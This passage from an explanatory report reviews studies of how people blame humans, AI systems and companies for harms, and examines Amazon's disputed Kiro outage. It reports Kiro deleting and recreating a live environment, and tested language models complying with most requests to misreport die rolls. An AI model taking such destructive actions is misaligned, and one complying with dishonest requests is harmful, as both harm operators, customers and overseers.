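The three views predict that people will blame different parties, so they can't all be right as general claims. The findings behind them may still be compatible, because the researchers asked different questions. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado list earlier studies in which people held machines more responsible than humans (in driving, everyday collaboration and algorithmic recommendations), about equally responsible (in healthcare) and less responsible (on a farm). Differences in setting don't fully explain these results, because even studies of driving disagree with each other.

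### More blame than whom?

A finding that people "blame the human more" could mean that they blame the human more than the AI, more than they would if the human's partner were a human colleague instead of an AI, or more than they would blame a human acting alone. The invented numbers below show how much blame, out of 100, one group of people might give for the same lending error.

| Who handled the loan (invented numbers) | Officer | Colleague | AI |
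|---|---|---|---|
| Officer and AI | 65 | | 50 |
| Officer and colleague | 60 | 60 | |
| Officer alone | 80 | | |
| AI alone | | | 85 |

Researchers can describe the same ratings correctly and still reach different conclusions, depending on which two they compare. If they compare the officer with her AI partner (65 against 50), they will report that people blame the human more than the AI. If they compare her with an officer who had a human colleague (65 against 60), they will report that people blame someone more for working with an AI. If they compare her with an officer working alone (65 against 80), they will report that people blame someone less for working with an AI. They could also compare an AI working alone with an officer working alone (85 against 80) and conclude that people blame machines more than humans.

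The studies made different comparisons. Nyilasy and colleagues compared an employee who had an AI partner with one who had a human colleague. Awad and colleagues mainly compared a human and a machine in the same car, while Franklin and colleagues compared a machine driving alone with a human driving alone. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) also contrasts the two driving studies and concludes that whether the human or the machine gets more blame depends on the comparison.

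Summaries can omit the conditions under which a finding holds. A subheading in *Semi-Autonomous Cars*, the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's announcement of the research by Awad and Levine, states that people are "more likely to blame human drivers than intelligent cars for accidents". In the experiments, this was true only when both drivers had made a mistake.

One disagreement remains even when both experiments compare a lone machine with a lone human. Awad and colleagues' participants gave each about 76 points, but Franklin and colleagues' participants blamed the machine more. The type of crash may be part of the reason. Awad and colleagues described a driver who stayed on course towards a pedestrian, which resembles the simple situations in which Franklin and colleagues' second study found no clear difference. But Franklin and colleagues' first study did find a clear difference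 in simple situations, so the type of crash can't fully explain the disagreement.

### What the scale does to the answer

The choice of scale can also make people seem to blame a human more when the human's partner is a machine. When both drivers failed in Awad and colleagues' first study, two humans got equal blame, but a human who shared the car with a machine got 56% to 59% of the total because participants rated the machine lower. A slider with the human at one end and the partner at the other would make the human with a machine partner seem 6 to 9 points more responsible, even though participants rated the human about the same in both cases.

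That is close to the 7 to 13 points that Nyilasy and colleagues found with such a slider. So their participants may have been more lenient towards the AI without being harsher towards the employee. The conversion is rough because dividing up average ratings is not the same as asking each person to divide the blame.

Joo (2024), in *It's the AI's fault, not mine*, used both kinds of scale. The three studies covered wrongs based on real incidents, such as an algorithm that put high-status staff ahead of front-line doctors for COVID-19 vaccines. In the first study, 180 people divided 100% of the responsibility, on average giving 40% to the programmer, 35% to the company, 17% to the government and 8% to the AI. People who saw more of a mind in the AI gave it a larger share and the company a smaller one.

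Joo then made the AI more human-like for only some participants. In the second study, 163 people rated each party's fault separately on a scale from 1 to 7. In the third, 101 people divided 100% of the fault among five parties, including the team that managed the AI.

| Party and scale | Plain AI | Human-like AI |
|---|---|---|
| AI, separate rating | 2.36 | 3.03 |
| Company, separate rating | 5.63 | 6.04 |
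| AI, share of 100% | 5.8% | 10.2% |
| Company, share of 100% | 29.5% | 23.2% |

Participants blamed the human-like AI more on both scales, but they blamed the company less only when they had to divide a fixed total. When they rated the company separately, its rating rose slightly, though not significantly. Converting separate ratings into shares can turn a rise into a fall. In the second study, if the lowest rating, "not at all", counts as zero, the company's share of the blame fell from 31.3% in the plain version to 30.7% in the human-like version, because blame for the AI grew faster.

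The two experiments also used different stories, so the scale may not be the only reason their results conflict. The evidence from the third study is weak because neither the AI's gain nor the company's loss would be significant on an ordinary two-sided test. Joo used one-sided tests, which can detect a difference only in the predicted direction.

People sometimes blame one party less because they blame another more, even when they aren't told to divide the blame. Carro and Lagnado used separate scales, yet dividing the AI into two parts lowered the blame for a user who had only asked for money. They connect this with earlier research in which people held each party less responsible when several parties' actions were more than enough to cause the outcome.

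The evidence on whether a machine's involvement reduces total blame is mixed. *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions* surveyed people in the United States, Japan and Germany about military cases and found that a human–robot team as a whole received about as much blame as a team of two humans. But in Awad and colleagues' study of cars, the separate blame ratings for the two parties add up to about 130 for a human and a machine and 148 for two humans. People may judge a team differently when they rate it as one party.

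### Autonomy and minds

People's beliefs about the AI also affect how they judge it. Nyilasy and colleagues found that perceived autonomy, but not perceived mind, could account for part of their effect. But they tested the two explanations in separate studies with different scales. Participants rated autonomy on the same kind of two-ended slider they had just used for responsibility, which could by itself make the two sets of answers agree. They rated mind on a seven-point scale about the partner only, which combined thinking (making plans and remembering things) with feeling (understanding how others feel).

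Researchers who varied the machine's description found that how much of a mind it seems to have does affect blame. In Joo's second study, the human-like AI had a name, a height, hobbies and a dog. In the third, it was a guitar player called Tony, but the story also said that it could "make intentional decisions". Part of the extra blame may therefore be due to Tony's autonomy rather than its personality.

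In *Playing the Blame Game with Robots*, Kneer and Stuart varied a robot's abilities more systematically. Their 347 participants read about the potato-farming robot Jarvis, which knew that a new fertiliser had a 20% chance of polluting the groundwater but used it anyway. The simplest Jarvis had concepts such as potatoes and dollars but not pollution or human health. The second also had the concepts of pollution and human health, could hold a conversation, and could form and test ideas about what people were thinking. The third also had something like emotions. For instance, it learned "distress" by associating it with a low battery.

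Participants blamed the simplest robot much less than the other two and were much less willing to say that it knew about the risk. The emotions made no significant difference. People seem to blame a machine for taking a risk only if they believe it can understand the harm, as the path model would predict, but they don't need to believe that it can feel anything.

Kneer and Stuart also conclude that a sophisticated robot draws blame away from the company using it, but their evidence for this is weaker. Participants considered the company's decision less wrong and less reckless when the robot was more sophisticated, but the drop in blame fell just short of statistical significance. The robot's sophistication accounted for about 13% of the variation in blame for the robot and less than 2% of the variation in blame for the company.

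The wording of the question suggests another explanation. Participants rated how much blame the company deserved "for having Jarvis manage the fields". Putting a robot that has no concept of human health in charge of fertiliser is a worse decision than using one that understands the danger. The company may have got less blame when Jarvis understood the danger because it had made a better decision, not because blame shifted to the robot.

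Dawtry and Callan (2023), in *Hazardous machinery*, found no such shift when they asked about the harm itself. In their first study, 145 people read short accounts of workplace accidents involving either "an autonomous robot" or "a machine", with everything else the same. Calling the device an autonomous robot raised blame for it by about 0.3 points on a seven-point scale but did not change blame for the manager in charge of safety.

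In another of their studies, 282 people read about a military raid in which a robot fired its machine gun and a girl later died. When the robot had more advanced senses and needed less human oversight, average blame for the robot rose from 2.95 to 3.53. Blame for the officer who ordered its use stayed at about 5.0, and the change for the operator, from 4.90 to 4.73, was not significant.

These studies disagree about whether seeing feelings in an AI affects blame. In Joo's first study, seeing feelings and personality in the AI predicted blame more strongly than seeing awareness and planning did. Dawtry and Callan found that only seeing awareness and planning mattered, but almost none of their participants thought the machines could feel, so the research had little chance of detecting an effect of feelings. Human-likeness may also affect blame differently within a hierarchy. *Low-rank human-like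 agents are trusted more and blamed less in human-autonomy teaming* reports less blame for human-like agents with a low rank.

The findings on autonomy are easier to reconcile. *Anthropomorphism-based causal and responsibility attributions to robots* describes a study by Kim and Hinds in which people gave more credit or blame to a robot that behaved autonomously, even when this behaviour did not directly contribute to the task. People blame an AI more if they think it is free to act, and may blame its human partner more if they don't. Different beliefs about autonomy can therefore lead people to blame the nearest person in one study and the machine in another.

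### Whether blaming software makes sense

Some people refuse to blame a machine no matter how autonomous it seems. Lima and colleagues ran three studies with 1,153 people. The first was about a woman named Taylor whose job application was rejected. The later ones were set in a hospital where an AI system decided how urgently Taylor needed care. The system treated her as a non-urgent case and gave no reason, a medical reason, or a discriminatory reason. Taylor then either received medication or died.

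Discrimination mainly increased blame for the developer, and Taylor's death mainly increased blame for the hospital. Neither changed blame for the AI much. Giving an ordinary reason for the decision did not change blame for anyone, which counts against the hope that explanations will help people see which human is responsible.

Participants' explanations predicted how much they blamed the AI far better than the other variables in the researchers' statistical model. The researchers sorted explanations from 993 people into categories that could overlap. Of these people, 417 pointed to the machine's part in the decision or said the system was to blame, and 174 rejected the idea of blaming software at all. The two attitudes were associated with a difference of about 3.1 points in blame for the AI on a scale from 0 to 6. The model explained 44% of the variation in that blame with the categories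 included, and only 3% without them.

These figures probably overstate the attitude's effect on the ratings. Participants were explaining the rating they had just given, so someone who wrote that "the system is to blame" was partly repeating the answer. Lima and colleagues also tried to change people's beliefs about the AI by telling some participants that the system had learned whom to prioritise without explicit rules from its developer, but this barely affected how autonomous people thought it was.

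An average can combine two groups with very different ideas about machines. Suppose one sample has 20 percentage points more people who reject blaming software than another, and 20 percentage points fewer who accept it. If the two groups' average ratings differ by 3.1 points, average blame for the AI would differ between the samples by about 0.6 points, or a tenth of the scale. That difference is as large as several of the effects in this debate.

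Answers in the loan-team experiments varied widely, which is consistent with such a mix. When the team had falsified client information, the standard deviation of the answers was about 23 points with an AI partner and 11 with a human one.

Lima and colleagues also found that people who pointed to the machine blamed the developer slightly more. Some may see the developer and its system as a single party. Others may blame the developer as they would a supervisor for a subordinate's mistake.

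### Judging oneself and judging others

Compared with observers, people who took part in a decision have an additional reason to blame the AI. Joo describes research by Dong and Bocian in which people held AI responsible for their own wrongs but not for other people's. When a person and an AI acted together, the person tended to take responsibility for a good outcome but not a bad one.

Nyilasy and colleagues' participants also blamed themselves less than they blamed another employee, but in both cases the human's share of the blame rose by about as much when the partner was an AI rather than a human. Participants' own involvement can therefore change whether the human gets more blame than the AI without changing whether the human gets more blame with an AI partner than with a human one.

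Small changes in method can also reverse whether people hold the human or the AI more responsible. Participants who imagined that their own team had discriminated against applicants assigned slightly more responsibility to the AI than to themselves when they answered with one slider, but slightly more to themselves when they answered with three.

All of these participants only imagined the situation. An employee who might lose her job over the loans has a much stronger motive to blame the AI, so these experiments probably underestimate how much involvement matters.

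### Whether anyone knows who did it

Most researchers told participants what each party had done. When the culprit is unknown, people also have to guess who acted. In the falsification case, participants gave the employee about 65 points of blame and the AI 35. They might have thought there was a 65% chance that the employee falsified the information, and considered the act equally blameworthy whoever did it. Or they might have thought the two were equally likely to have done it, but that it was nearly twice as blameworthy for an employee as for an AI. Only the first explanation is consistent with the conduct view, but the slider responses fit both.

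| Study | Situation | Comparison | Measure | Culprit known? | Who got more blame |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Awad and colleagues | Car with two drivers | Human and machine in one car | Separate ratings | Yes | The one that erred; the human if both did |
| Franklin and colleagues | Driving mistakes | Lone human and lone machine | Separate ratings | Yes | Machine |
| Stojilović and colleagues | Crash at an intersection | Lone human and lone machine | Separate ratings | Driver known, cause open at first | Machine slightly, then neither |
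| Nyilasy and colleagues | Loan team | AI partner and human partner | Two-ended sliders | No | Human with an AI partner |
| Stuart and Kneer | Polluted groundwater | Robot, employee and company | Separate ratings | Yes | Employee and company, in most versions |
| Carro and Lagnado | Hacked bank | User and AI, then roles swapped | Separate ratings | Yes | Whoever chose the crime; the human for the same act |
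| Kneer and Stuart | Risky fertiliser | Simple and sophisticated robots | Separate ratings | Yes | Sophisticated robot |
| Dawtry and Callan | Accidents and a military raid | Robots and machines; simple and advanced robots | Separate ratings | Device known, circumstances partly unclear | Robot; advanced robot |
| Joo | Wrongs based on real incidents | Plain and human-like AI | Shares and separate ratings | Yes | Human-like AI |

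Only Nyilasy and colleagues left it open which party had made the error. They were also the only ones to use a two-ended slider, and all their stories were about bank loans. Nobody can tell from these studies whether the employee's larger share of the blame comes from the uncertainty, the slider or the setting.

### An experiment that could decide

A better experiment would separate beliefs about who acted from judgments of how much blame they deserve. Participants could read about a lending error by a team of a loan officer and either an AI or a human colleague. Some would learn that the officer made the error, and others that her partner did. The rest would learn that nobody knows who made it, but that past audits traced half of such errors to each team member. The officer could overrule her partner in only half of the stories.

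The study would have twelve versions. Participants would rate the officer, her partner, the bank and any vendor separately. They would also rate how likely each team member was to have made the error and how much of a duty each party had to prevent it. The researchers would preregister the study.

The versions with a known culprit would show how much blame the officer should get when the culprit is unknown. Suppose people give her 70 points of blame when she made the error and 20 when the AI did. If both were equally likely to have made it, she should get the average, 45. If people instead gave her 60, the uncertainty itself would have shifted blame towards her, which would be good evidence of misattribution.

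If people blame the nearest person, the officer should get more blame than this weighted average when her partner is an AI, but not when her partner is a colleague, even if she had no power to overrule the AI. If people are harsher on machines, the AI should get more blame than a colleague for the same known error, or more than its own weighted average when it is unclear who made the error. If people assign blame by conduct, the type of partner should make little difference once the error, the odds and the duties are the same.

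If ratings have a standard deviation of 30 points, an experiment would need about 220 people per version to have an 80% chance of detecting an eight-point gap between two versions. Twelve versions would need about 2,640 people, roughly as many as Stojilović and colleagues recruited. Another 880 could use a two-ended slider to judge the four versions in which the culprit is unknown, which would measure the effect of the scale directly.

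If the officer's blame matches the weighted average in every version, the extra responsibility she gets for working with an AI probably comes from the scale or from mistaken guesses about who made the error. Reliable error rates could correct those guesses.

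## When an AI's part is only claimed or suspected

In most of these experiments, participants could rely on what the researchers told them about the AI's part. After a real incident, people often hear about the AI's part from someone who has something to lose. MJ Rathbun's operator said that the agent had acted alone, which made the attack look like carelessness. After an outage in December 2025, Amazon blamed a user's mistake, not its AI coding agent. A politician caught on video can say that an AI made the video, which, if true, would mean there was no misconduct to blame anyone for.

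These are all claims made after the event. People can also prepare to shift blame in advance by handing the decision to a machine, so that they can later say truthfully that they didn't make it.

### What a self-interested claim is worth

Suppose a loan officer shares an account with her bank's AI agent and says the agent sent an unlawful rejection letter. Before she speaks, an investigator thinks she and the agent are equally likely to have sent it. The more likely she would be to blame the agent for a letter she sent herself, the less her statement should change the investigator's mind. If she would blame the agent 95% of the time when it sent the letter and 60% of the time when she did, the probability that the agent sent it rises from 50% to 61%. If she would blame the agent either way, the probability stays at 50%.

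A statement that hurts the speaker is usually better evidence. If the officer says she sent the letter herself, the investigator has more reason to believe her, since few people would falsely admit to something that could get them fired.

Suspicion can mislead people in a similar way. Suppose 10 of a bank's 100 loan officers confirm the model's scores without reading the files. A manager correctly suspects 8 of them, but also suspects 18 of the 90 careful officers. The manager is right about 80% of the officers in each group, yet only 8 of the 26 suspected officers, or 31%, failed to read the files. If the manager blamed all 26, 18 careful officers would be blamed wrongly.

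### Dismissing real evidence as fake

The "liar's dividend" is the benefit of falsely calling true, damaging information fake. The term comes from Chesney and Citron, who were worried about deepfakes, which are realistic fake video, images or audio made with AI. In *The Liar's Dividend*, Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024) measured this benefit in five preregistered experiments with 15,287 American adults.

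Participants learned about a real scandal in which one of four politicians, two Democrats and two Republicans, said something insensitive or embarrassing. In all five experiments, some participants read about the scandal, and in two, others watched a video of it. In four experiments, the politician then either stayed silent or called the story false. Some of the false denials stressed how hard it is to know what is real, and others accused opponents of being behind the story. The researchers had written the denials and told participants so at the end.

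Participants then said whether they would support, defend, vote for or donate to the politician. The table shows how much a denial raised support compared with silence, in standard deviations, for the two experiments that used both text and video.

| The politician's claim | Text, 2021 | Text, 2022 | Video, 2021 | Video, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It is hard to know what is real | 0.19 | 0.24 | Not significant | Not significant |
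| Opponents are behind this | 0.15 | 0.21 | Not significant | 0.14 |

Denials of text stories have an effect on support for the politician that is modest but large enough to matter. In the 2021 experiment, about 44% of people who read the story without a response from the politician said they would not support that politician. After a denial, this fell to between 32% and 34%. Even supporters of the other party became somewhat more favourable towards the politician when the denial blamed opponents.

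It is less clear that people believed the denials. In earlier experiments, the denials did not significantly change whether participants believed the story. The last experiment used a more precise question, which was whether the politician had "really said" the words. Of the participants who saw no response from the politician, 44% thought so, compared with 35% or 36% of those who read a denial. Since all the scandals were real, the denials misled anyone they persuaded. Others may have believed the story and supported the politician anyway.

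When a denial mentions fakes, much of its benefit may come from the denial itself. In a separate experiment, Schiff and colleagues compared the claim that it is hard to know what is real with a plain denial and with an apology. The claim did better than the apology by 0.10 standard deviations, but its 0.06 lead over the plain denial was not statistically significant.

These results are also only indirect evidence about claims involving AI. Politicians responding to text said the story was false. Only those responding to video said it was a deepfake, and that claim mostly failed. The researchers think people find video more credible, but they also point out that the two denials differ in wording. Calling a video a deepfake implies that somebody went to the trouble of making one, which may sound less plausible than saying a reporter got something wrong.

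People's trust in video may have changed since the experiments, which ran from February 2021 to November 2022, before AI image and video tools became widely available. The share of participants who had never heard of deepfakes fell from 22% in the first experiment to 8% in the fourth. An honest person may also struggle to convince people that a video is real. Schiff and colleagues mention a case in Gabon, where an allegation that a video showing the president in good health was a deepfake helped to provoke a failed coup.

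Unlike a politician who says "the AI faked it", an operator who says "the AI did it" accepts that the harm happened and disputes only who caused it. Schiff and colleagues did not test this kind of claim. But the evidence after an AI incident is often text, such as logs, code changes and messages, so their results for text may be the better guide to how people would respond to such a claim. Those results suggest that an unsupported claim can help the person who makes it, though in another experiment Schiff and colleagues found that fact-checking can eliminate the gain.

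### Handing the decision to a machine

People delegated decisions to avoid blame long before they had AI. The usual baseline is Bartling and Fischbacher's experiments on delegation between humans. *Hiding Behind Machines* (Feier, Gogoll and Uhl, 2022) describes them as showing that delegating can shift blame and that people sometimes delegate for this reason. Other experiments found that delegating can shift blame even when the delegate had no real power, or when delegating itself ruled out a fair outcome.

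Feier and colleagues tested whether a machine works as well as a human delegate. In their laboratory experiment at a German university, 149 people had up to five minutes to solve ten visual logic puzzles. Each chose whether their own answers or an agent's would count. For 76 participants the agent was another person in the room, and for 73 it was an algorithm programmed to make as many mistakes as the people there did. A computer then picked one of the ten answers at random, and a third participant got extra money if it was right.

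That third participant could raise or lower the first person's pay by up to €4. They had to decide in advance what they would do in each case, depending on whether the person had delegated and whether the answer was right. When the answer was right, delegating made no significant difference. The table shows the average change in pay when the answer was wrong.

| Whose answer was wrong | Group with a human agent | Group with an algorithm |
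|---|---|---|
| The person's own | +€0.73 | +€0.85 |
| The agent's | +€0.83 | +€1.30 |
| Gain from delegating | €0.10 (not significant) | €0.44 (significant) |

Feier and colleagues conclude that delegating to a machine makes it easier to avoid punishment than delegating to another person does. People gained 44 cents by delegating to an algorithm that failed, compared with 10 cents by delegating to a human who failed. On average, participants rewarded people even for failures, so "avoiding punishment" here means getting a larger reward.

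The evidence for that comparison is weak. One gain was significant and the other was not, but this doesn't mean the two gains differ significantly from each other, and the researchers report no test of the difference. Based on their figures, a gap at least this large would appear about one time in five even if the type of agent made no difference. Reliably detecting a real difference of this size would take about 350 people per group, almost five times as many as they had.

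The human group also didn't show the blame shifting that earlier research had found, possibly because the agents in this experiment could make mistakes but not selfish choices. A delegate may draw blame away from the person who delegated by choosing selfishly, but not by getting a puzzle wrong. If so, the findings apply more to honest errors than to cases in which a machine does something its operator wanted but preferred not to do personally.

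Participants did not seem to expect the advantage. Of those who could delegate to the algorithm, 56% did so, compared with 46% of those who could delegate to a person, a difference that was not significant. People delegated mainly when they thought they had done badly on the puzzles, which is a good reason to delegate. They might behave differently if they learned that delegating to a machine protects them.

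### Taking advice from a machine

A person who makes the final decision can also point to the advice behind it. *The Algorithm Let Them Do It; The Algorithm Helped Them Do It?* (2022), a summary from MIT's Initiative on the Digital Economy, describes research on biased decisions in courts, hiring, admissions and healthcare. Participants held the human decision-maker less responsible when an AI system had given input, even though they expected the AI to be less accurate in these areas. Input from a human adviser had about the same effect. The summary gives no sample sizes or effect sizes, so the strength of the evidence is hard to judge.

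The main result here compares having an adviser with having none. The loan-team experiments by Nyilasy and colleagues instead compared an AI partner with a human one, and found that the employee's share of the responsibility was higher with the AI. Both results could hold if any adviser reduces the blame on a biased manager, but an AI reduces it less than a human when the adviser shares the decision as a full member of the team.

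The finding gives a biased manager a reason to ask for advice, or to claim afterwards that they followed it. If a manager had already decided to reject a candidate because of her race and then ran a hiring tool that happened to give her a low score, the AI's part in the decision would be an excuse. An observer who saw only the score and the rejection could not tell whether the manager had used the tool as an excuse or trusted it too much.

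### Vague instructions

Delegating may also change what people are willing to do. In *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025), participants privately observed ten die rolls and earned one cent for each point reported, so they could cheat by reporting higher numbers. Some reported the numbers themselves. Others had to leave the reporting to a machine, which they instructed by writing a rule for each number, choosing example reports for it to learn from, or setting a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit".

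About 95% of the people who reported the rolls themselves were honest. The share was about 75% among those who wrote rules, 50% among those who chose examples and 15% among those who set the dial. This first experiment had 597 participants. In a second experiment, 801 participants could choose whether to delegate, and those who did showed almost the same pattern.

Köbis and colleagues explain this by the moral discomfort of cheating. Someone who writes a rule telling the machine to report a 6 after rolling a 1 has explicitly told it to lie. Someone who turns a dial towards profit can leave the method to the machine and avoid thinking of themselves as a cheat. They can also say later that they never told it to lie. That would be true but a poor excuse, because the only way to make more money in this task was to report false numbers.

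Vague instructions may make people more willing to cheat and also reduce the blame they receive. In the bank-hacking experiments by Carro and Lagnado, participants blamed the user far less for asking the AI to make money quickly than for ordering the hack. If both effects hold, an operator has a good reason not to ask how the AI will meet a goal. But the participants had no sign that the user wanted a crime. They might have blamed the user much more if the user had known that cheating was the only way to reach the goal.

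In further experiments, 390 people wrote instructions for both human and machine agents in ordinary language, which is how most people now use AI agents. About a quarter of the instructions asked for some dishonesty. There was no evidence that people asked machines to cheat more than they asked humans to. But human agents often refused to cheat fully, although they would have earned more by complying. Three of the four AI models tested complied with 98% of such requests, and the fourth with 79%.

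Those models, GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3, are now old, and current ones may refuse more often. Warnings reduced compliance. The most effective one, added to the end of the user's instructions, explicitly banned misreporting die rolls. Such specific warnings are hard to use on a large scale because somebody has to foresee each type of cheating. An operator who wants deniability also has no reason to add one.

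Köbis and colleagues measured dishonesty rather than blame, but their results affect how an investigator should interpret a claim that "the AI did it on its own". An instruction that doesn't mention wrongdoing is weak evidence that the operator didn't want any, especially if the goal was hard to reach honestly.

### How responsible overseers feel

The person supervising an AI may sincerely believe that the AI made the decision. In *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026), 274 people watched videos of an autonomous delivery drone in ten critical situations, such as bad weather. They had up to seven seconds to choose a response to each. The screen listed six actions, but a simulated AI system could grey out those it classed as unsafe, leaving six, four, two or one available. Participants could also reject every action, though they almost never did.

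In the last situation, the drone crashed whatever participants chose. They then rated how responsible they and others were. Those with only one available action felt less responsible than everyone else and felt they had contributed less to the crash. Having two options instead of six made no significant difference.

This is partly reasonable, since someone with a single button has little control. But the people with more options couldn't have prevented the last crash either, so having a choice between actions that would all fail was apparently enough to make them feel responsible. Faas and colleagues warn that designers might be tempted to keep an overseer responsible by offering choices that make no difference. For example, a bank could give its loan officer "approve" and "reject" buttons but no time to read the file.

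The paper is inconsistent about whether the AI gained the responsibility that the overseers lost. Its abstract reports that ratings of the AI did not change with the number of options, but its results section reports a significant difference in those ratings between people who had one option and people who had six. Both report that ratings of the AI's developer did not change.

The experiment measured what overseers thought of themselves, and an outside observer might disagree with them. An overseer with one button could honestly say "the system decided", but a customer who lost a parcel might see only the person who pressed it and take the statement as an excuse.

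People don't always blame a machine for their own failures. Jia, Wu and Sundar, in *Do We Blame it on the Machine?*, sent 31 students on a treasure hunt with a navigation app and then told them, regardless of how they had done, that they had ranked first or 68th out of 74 players. The ranking did not significantly change how much they thought the app had acted deliberately. With so few participants, the experiment could have missed all but a very large effect, and thinking that an app acted deliberately isn't the same as blaming it.

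### Amazon and the Kiro outage

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division, offers a tool called Cost Explorer that shows customers what they are spending. In mid-December 2025, the tool was disrupted for 13 hours in one of AWS's two regions in mainland China. The Financial Times reported on the disruption in February 2026, citing four people familiar with the matter. They said that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, make changes, and that Kiro had decided to "delete and recreate the environment", according to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*.

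Employees also described a second incident, involving another Amazon AI tool, Q Developer. A senior employee said that engineers had let the AI agent resolve a problem "without intervention" and that the outages were "small but entirely foreseeable". The newspaper reported that Amazon treated its AI tools as an extension of the engineers using them and gave the tools the same permissions. In both incidents, the engineers did not need a second person's approval, which Amazon normally required.

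Amazon called the December outage "user error, not AI error", according to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*. The company said that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected" and that the involvement of AI tools was a coincidence. In a public statement, Amazon argued that the same problem could occur with any developer tool or manual change. It stressed how small the outage was and said that no customers had asked about it. It also called the newspaper's claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". A spokesperson later told GeekWire that this event had taken place elsewhere in Amazon, so the company was not denying that it happened.

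### How both descriptions can be true

The two sides agree on more than their wording suggests. Amazon accepts that an AI tool was involved, and the insiders accept that engineers let it work on its own. If their accounts are accurate, any one of several changes would probably have prevented the outage.

| What could have been different | Who could have changed it |
|---|---|
| The engineer's role had narrower permissions | Whoever set up or checked the role |
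| A second engineer had to approve the change | Managers who set the rules for AI tools |
| The engineer checked the plan and stopped it | The engineer |
| Kiro chose a less drastic fix | Kiro's developers |

"User error" refers to the permissions, and "AI error" refers to Kiro's choice. Both are causes under the broad test used by Porter and colleagues, because the outage would not have happened without both. Chockler and Halpern's measure would also give each a responsibility of 1, since changing either one alone would have prevented the outage. Showing that the permissions were wrong is therefore not evidence that Kiro's choice was right.

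Amazon's description doesn't explain why Kiro treated deleting a working environment as a sensible solution, or why an engineer could give an agent so much power without anyone else checking. The insiders' description, at least in its shortest form, leaves out the people who gave Kiro that power. Readers who see a headline that an AI deleted a system could imagine that it broke through its controls, when the controls were apparently missing.

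Neither side has explained what happened to Kiro's request for permission. CRN's *AWS Outage Was 'Not AI' Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms* quotes AWS as saying that Kiro asks for authorisation by default before taking any action and that users configure what it can do. If so, either someone approved the deletion or someone had changed the settings so that Kiro didn't have to ask. An engineer who approved the plan after reading it made a bad decision, while one who clicked "yes" out of habit gave only nominal approval. If another team had turned off the requests months earlier, the engineer might never have had a chance to object. All three would count as "user error", but the engineer would deserve very different amounts of blame in each case.

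The word "user" also leaves unclear whose error it was. It suggests an individual engineer, but someone else may have set up the permissions. Amazon built Kiro, gave it to its staff and employed the people who set it to work, so it was the developer, deployer and operator. Describing the outage as a user's mistake shifts blame away from a product that Amazon also sells, but Amazon is answerable whether the fault lay with the product or the user.

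### Whether the AI's involvement was a coincidence

Amazon's strongest argument is that a person with the same permissions could have caused the same outage. Gizmodo accepts this but replies that an AI agent caused this one. That is correct, but it doesn't show that using the agent made an outage more likely.

Whether the AI's involvement was a coincidence depends on how often an engineer and an agent would each make such a mistake. Suppose an engineer with these permissions would wrongly delete an environment once in 10,000 tasks and an agent would do it once in 1,000. The same thing could happen with a person, but using the agent would make it ten times as likely, so calling its involvement a coincidence would be misleading. If both made the mistake once in 10,000 tasks, "coincidence" would be fair. Amazon said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, which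 is the right kind of argument, but its public statement gave no error rates.

Amazon also introduced new safeguards after the outage, including mandatory peer review for access to live systems. A second reviewer can catch a bad change whether a person or an agent proposed it, so the new rule fits Amazon's claim of user error at least as well as it fits the insiders' account, although The Decoder thinks it casts doubt on Amazon's claim. The rule is better evidence against Amazon's managers, because it shows that they could have required a review earlier.

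Both sides had reasons to describe the outage as they did. Amazon sells Kiro, and its leaders wanted 80% of staff to use it every week, according to Engadget. Some engineers reportedly preferred other companies' tools, so they may have been quick to fault Kiro. Amazon did blame a bug in its automation software for a more serious, 15-hour outage in October 2025, but it wasn't selling that software as an AI agent that customers could trust with their own systems.

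Each side's conclusions are weak evidence, because each would probably have said much the same whatever had happened. The details that hurt a side's own case are more useful. Amazon admitted that an AI tool was involved and that permissions were too broad. The senior employee who called the outages foreseeable also said that colleagues had let the agent work without intervening. Together, these admissions support the view that people gave an agent too much power and did not supervise it, and that the agent then made a destructive choice.

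### A second dispute at Amazon

The same argument arose again in March 2026, after Amazon's retail website had four serious incidents in a week, including one that kept shoppers from checking out for six hours. Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, describes an internal document that at first listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents going back months. According to the Financial Times, which saw both versions, someone deleted the reference before the meeting for which the document was written.

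Amazon replied that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and that none involved code written by AI. In the incident that did involve AI tools, an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that a tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. But Fortune (2026) quotes the company as saying that this incident's cause "was unrelated to AI". By that account, Amazon's systems had allowed a user's error to have a broader impact than it should have.

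These statements are compatible only if "the cause" means the weakness that let the error spread, not the bad advice that led to the error. Amazon has a better case here than it had with Kiro, because the engineer made the change and the wiki was wrong before any AI read it. A colleague relying on the same page might have given the same advice. But an engineer who had opened the page herself might have noticed that it was out of date, and the AI's answer may have hidden that clue.

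The deleted reference is harder to interpret. The first version is worth taking seriously because its author was writing for colleagues before the dispute became public, and had less reason than a spokesperson to protect the company's image. But early explanations of an outage are often wrong, and a manager might have removed this one because the incidents turned out to have separate causes, as Amazon says they did. An outsider would need to know who deleted the reference and what they had learned by then to tell whether the deletion was a correction or a cover-up.

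## Where blame goes when the AI cannot be held liable

Even if Amazon had agreed that Kiro caused the outage, no customer could have sued Kiro. An AI system is not a legal person, so it cannot be a defendant or pay compensation. Anyone who blames the AI has to decide whether to hold a person or company responsible instead. Philosophers disagree about whether there is always someone who can fairly be held responsible. Researchers have also asked mock jurors, people who judge an invented lawsuit as if they were on a jury, whether a person or company should be.

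### The responsibility gap

A responsibility gap exists when a machine causes harm and no person seems fairly answerable for it. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, starts from the principle that people are responsible only for what they can foresee and control. He uses a candle to show how this works with ordinary products. People know how candles behave, so someone who burns down their house with one is responsible. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because no user could have expected it.

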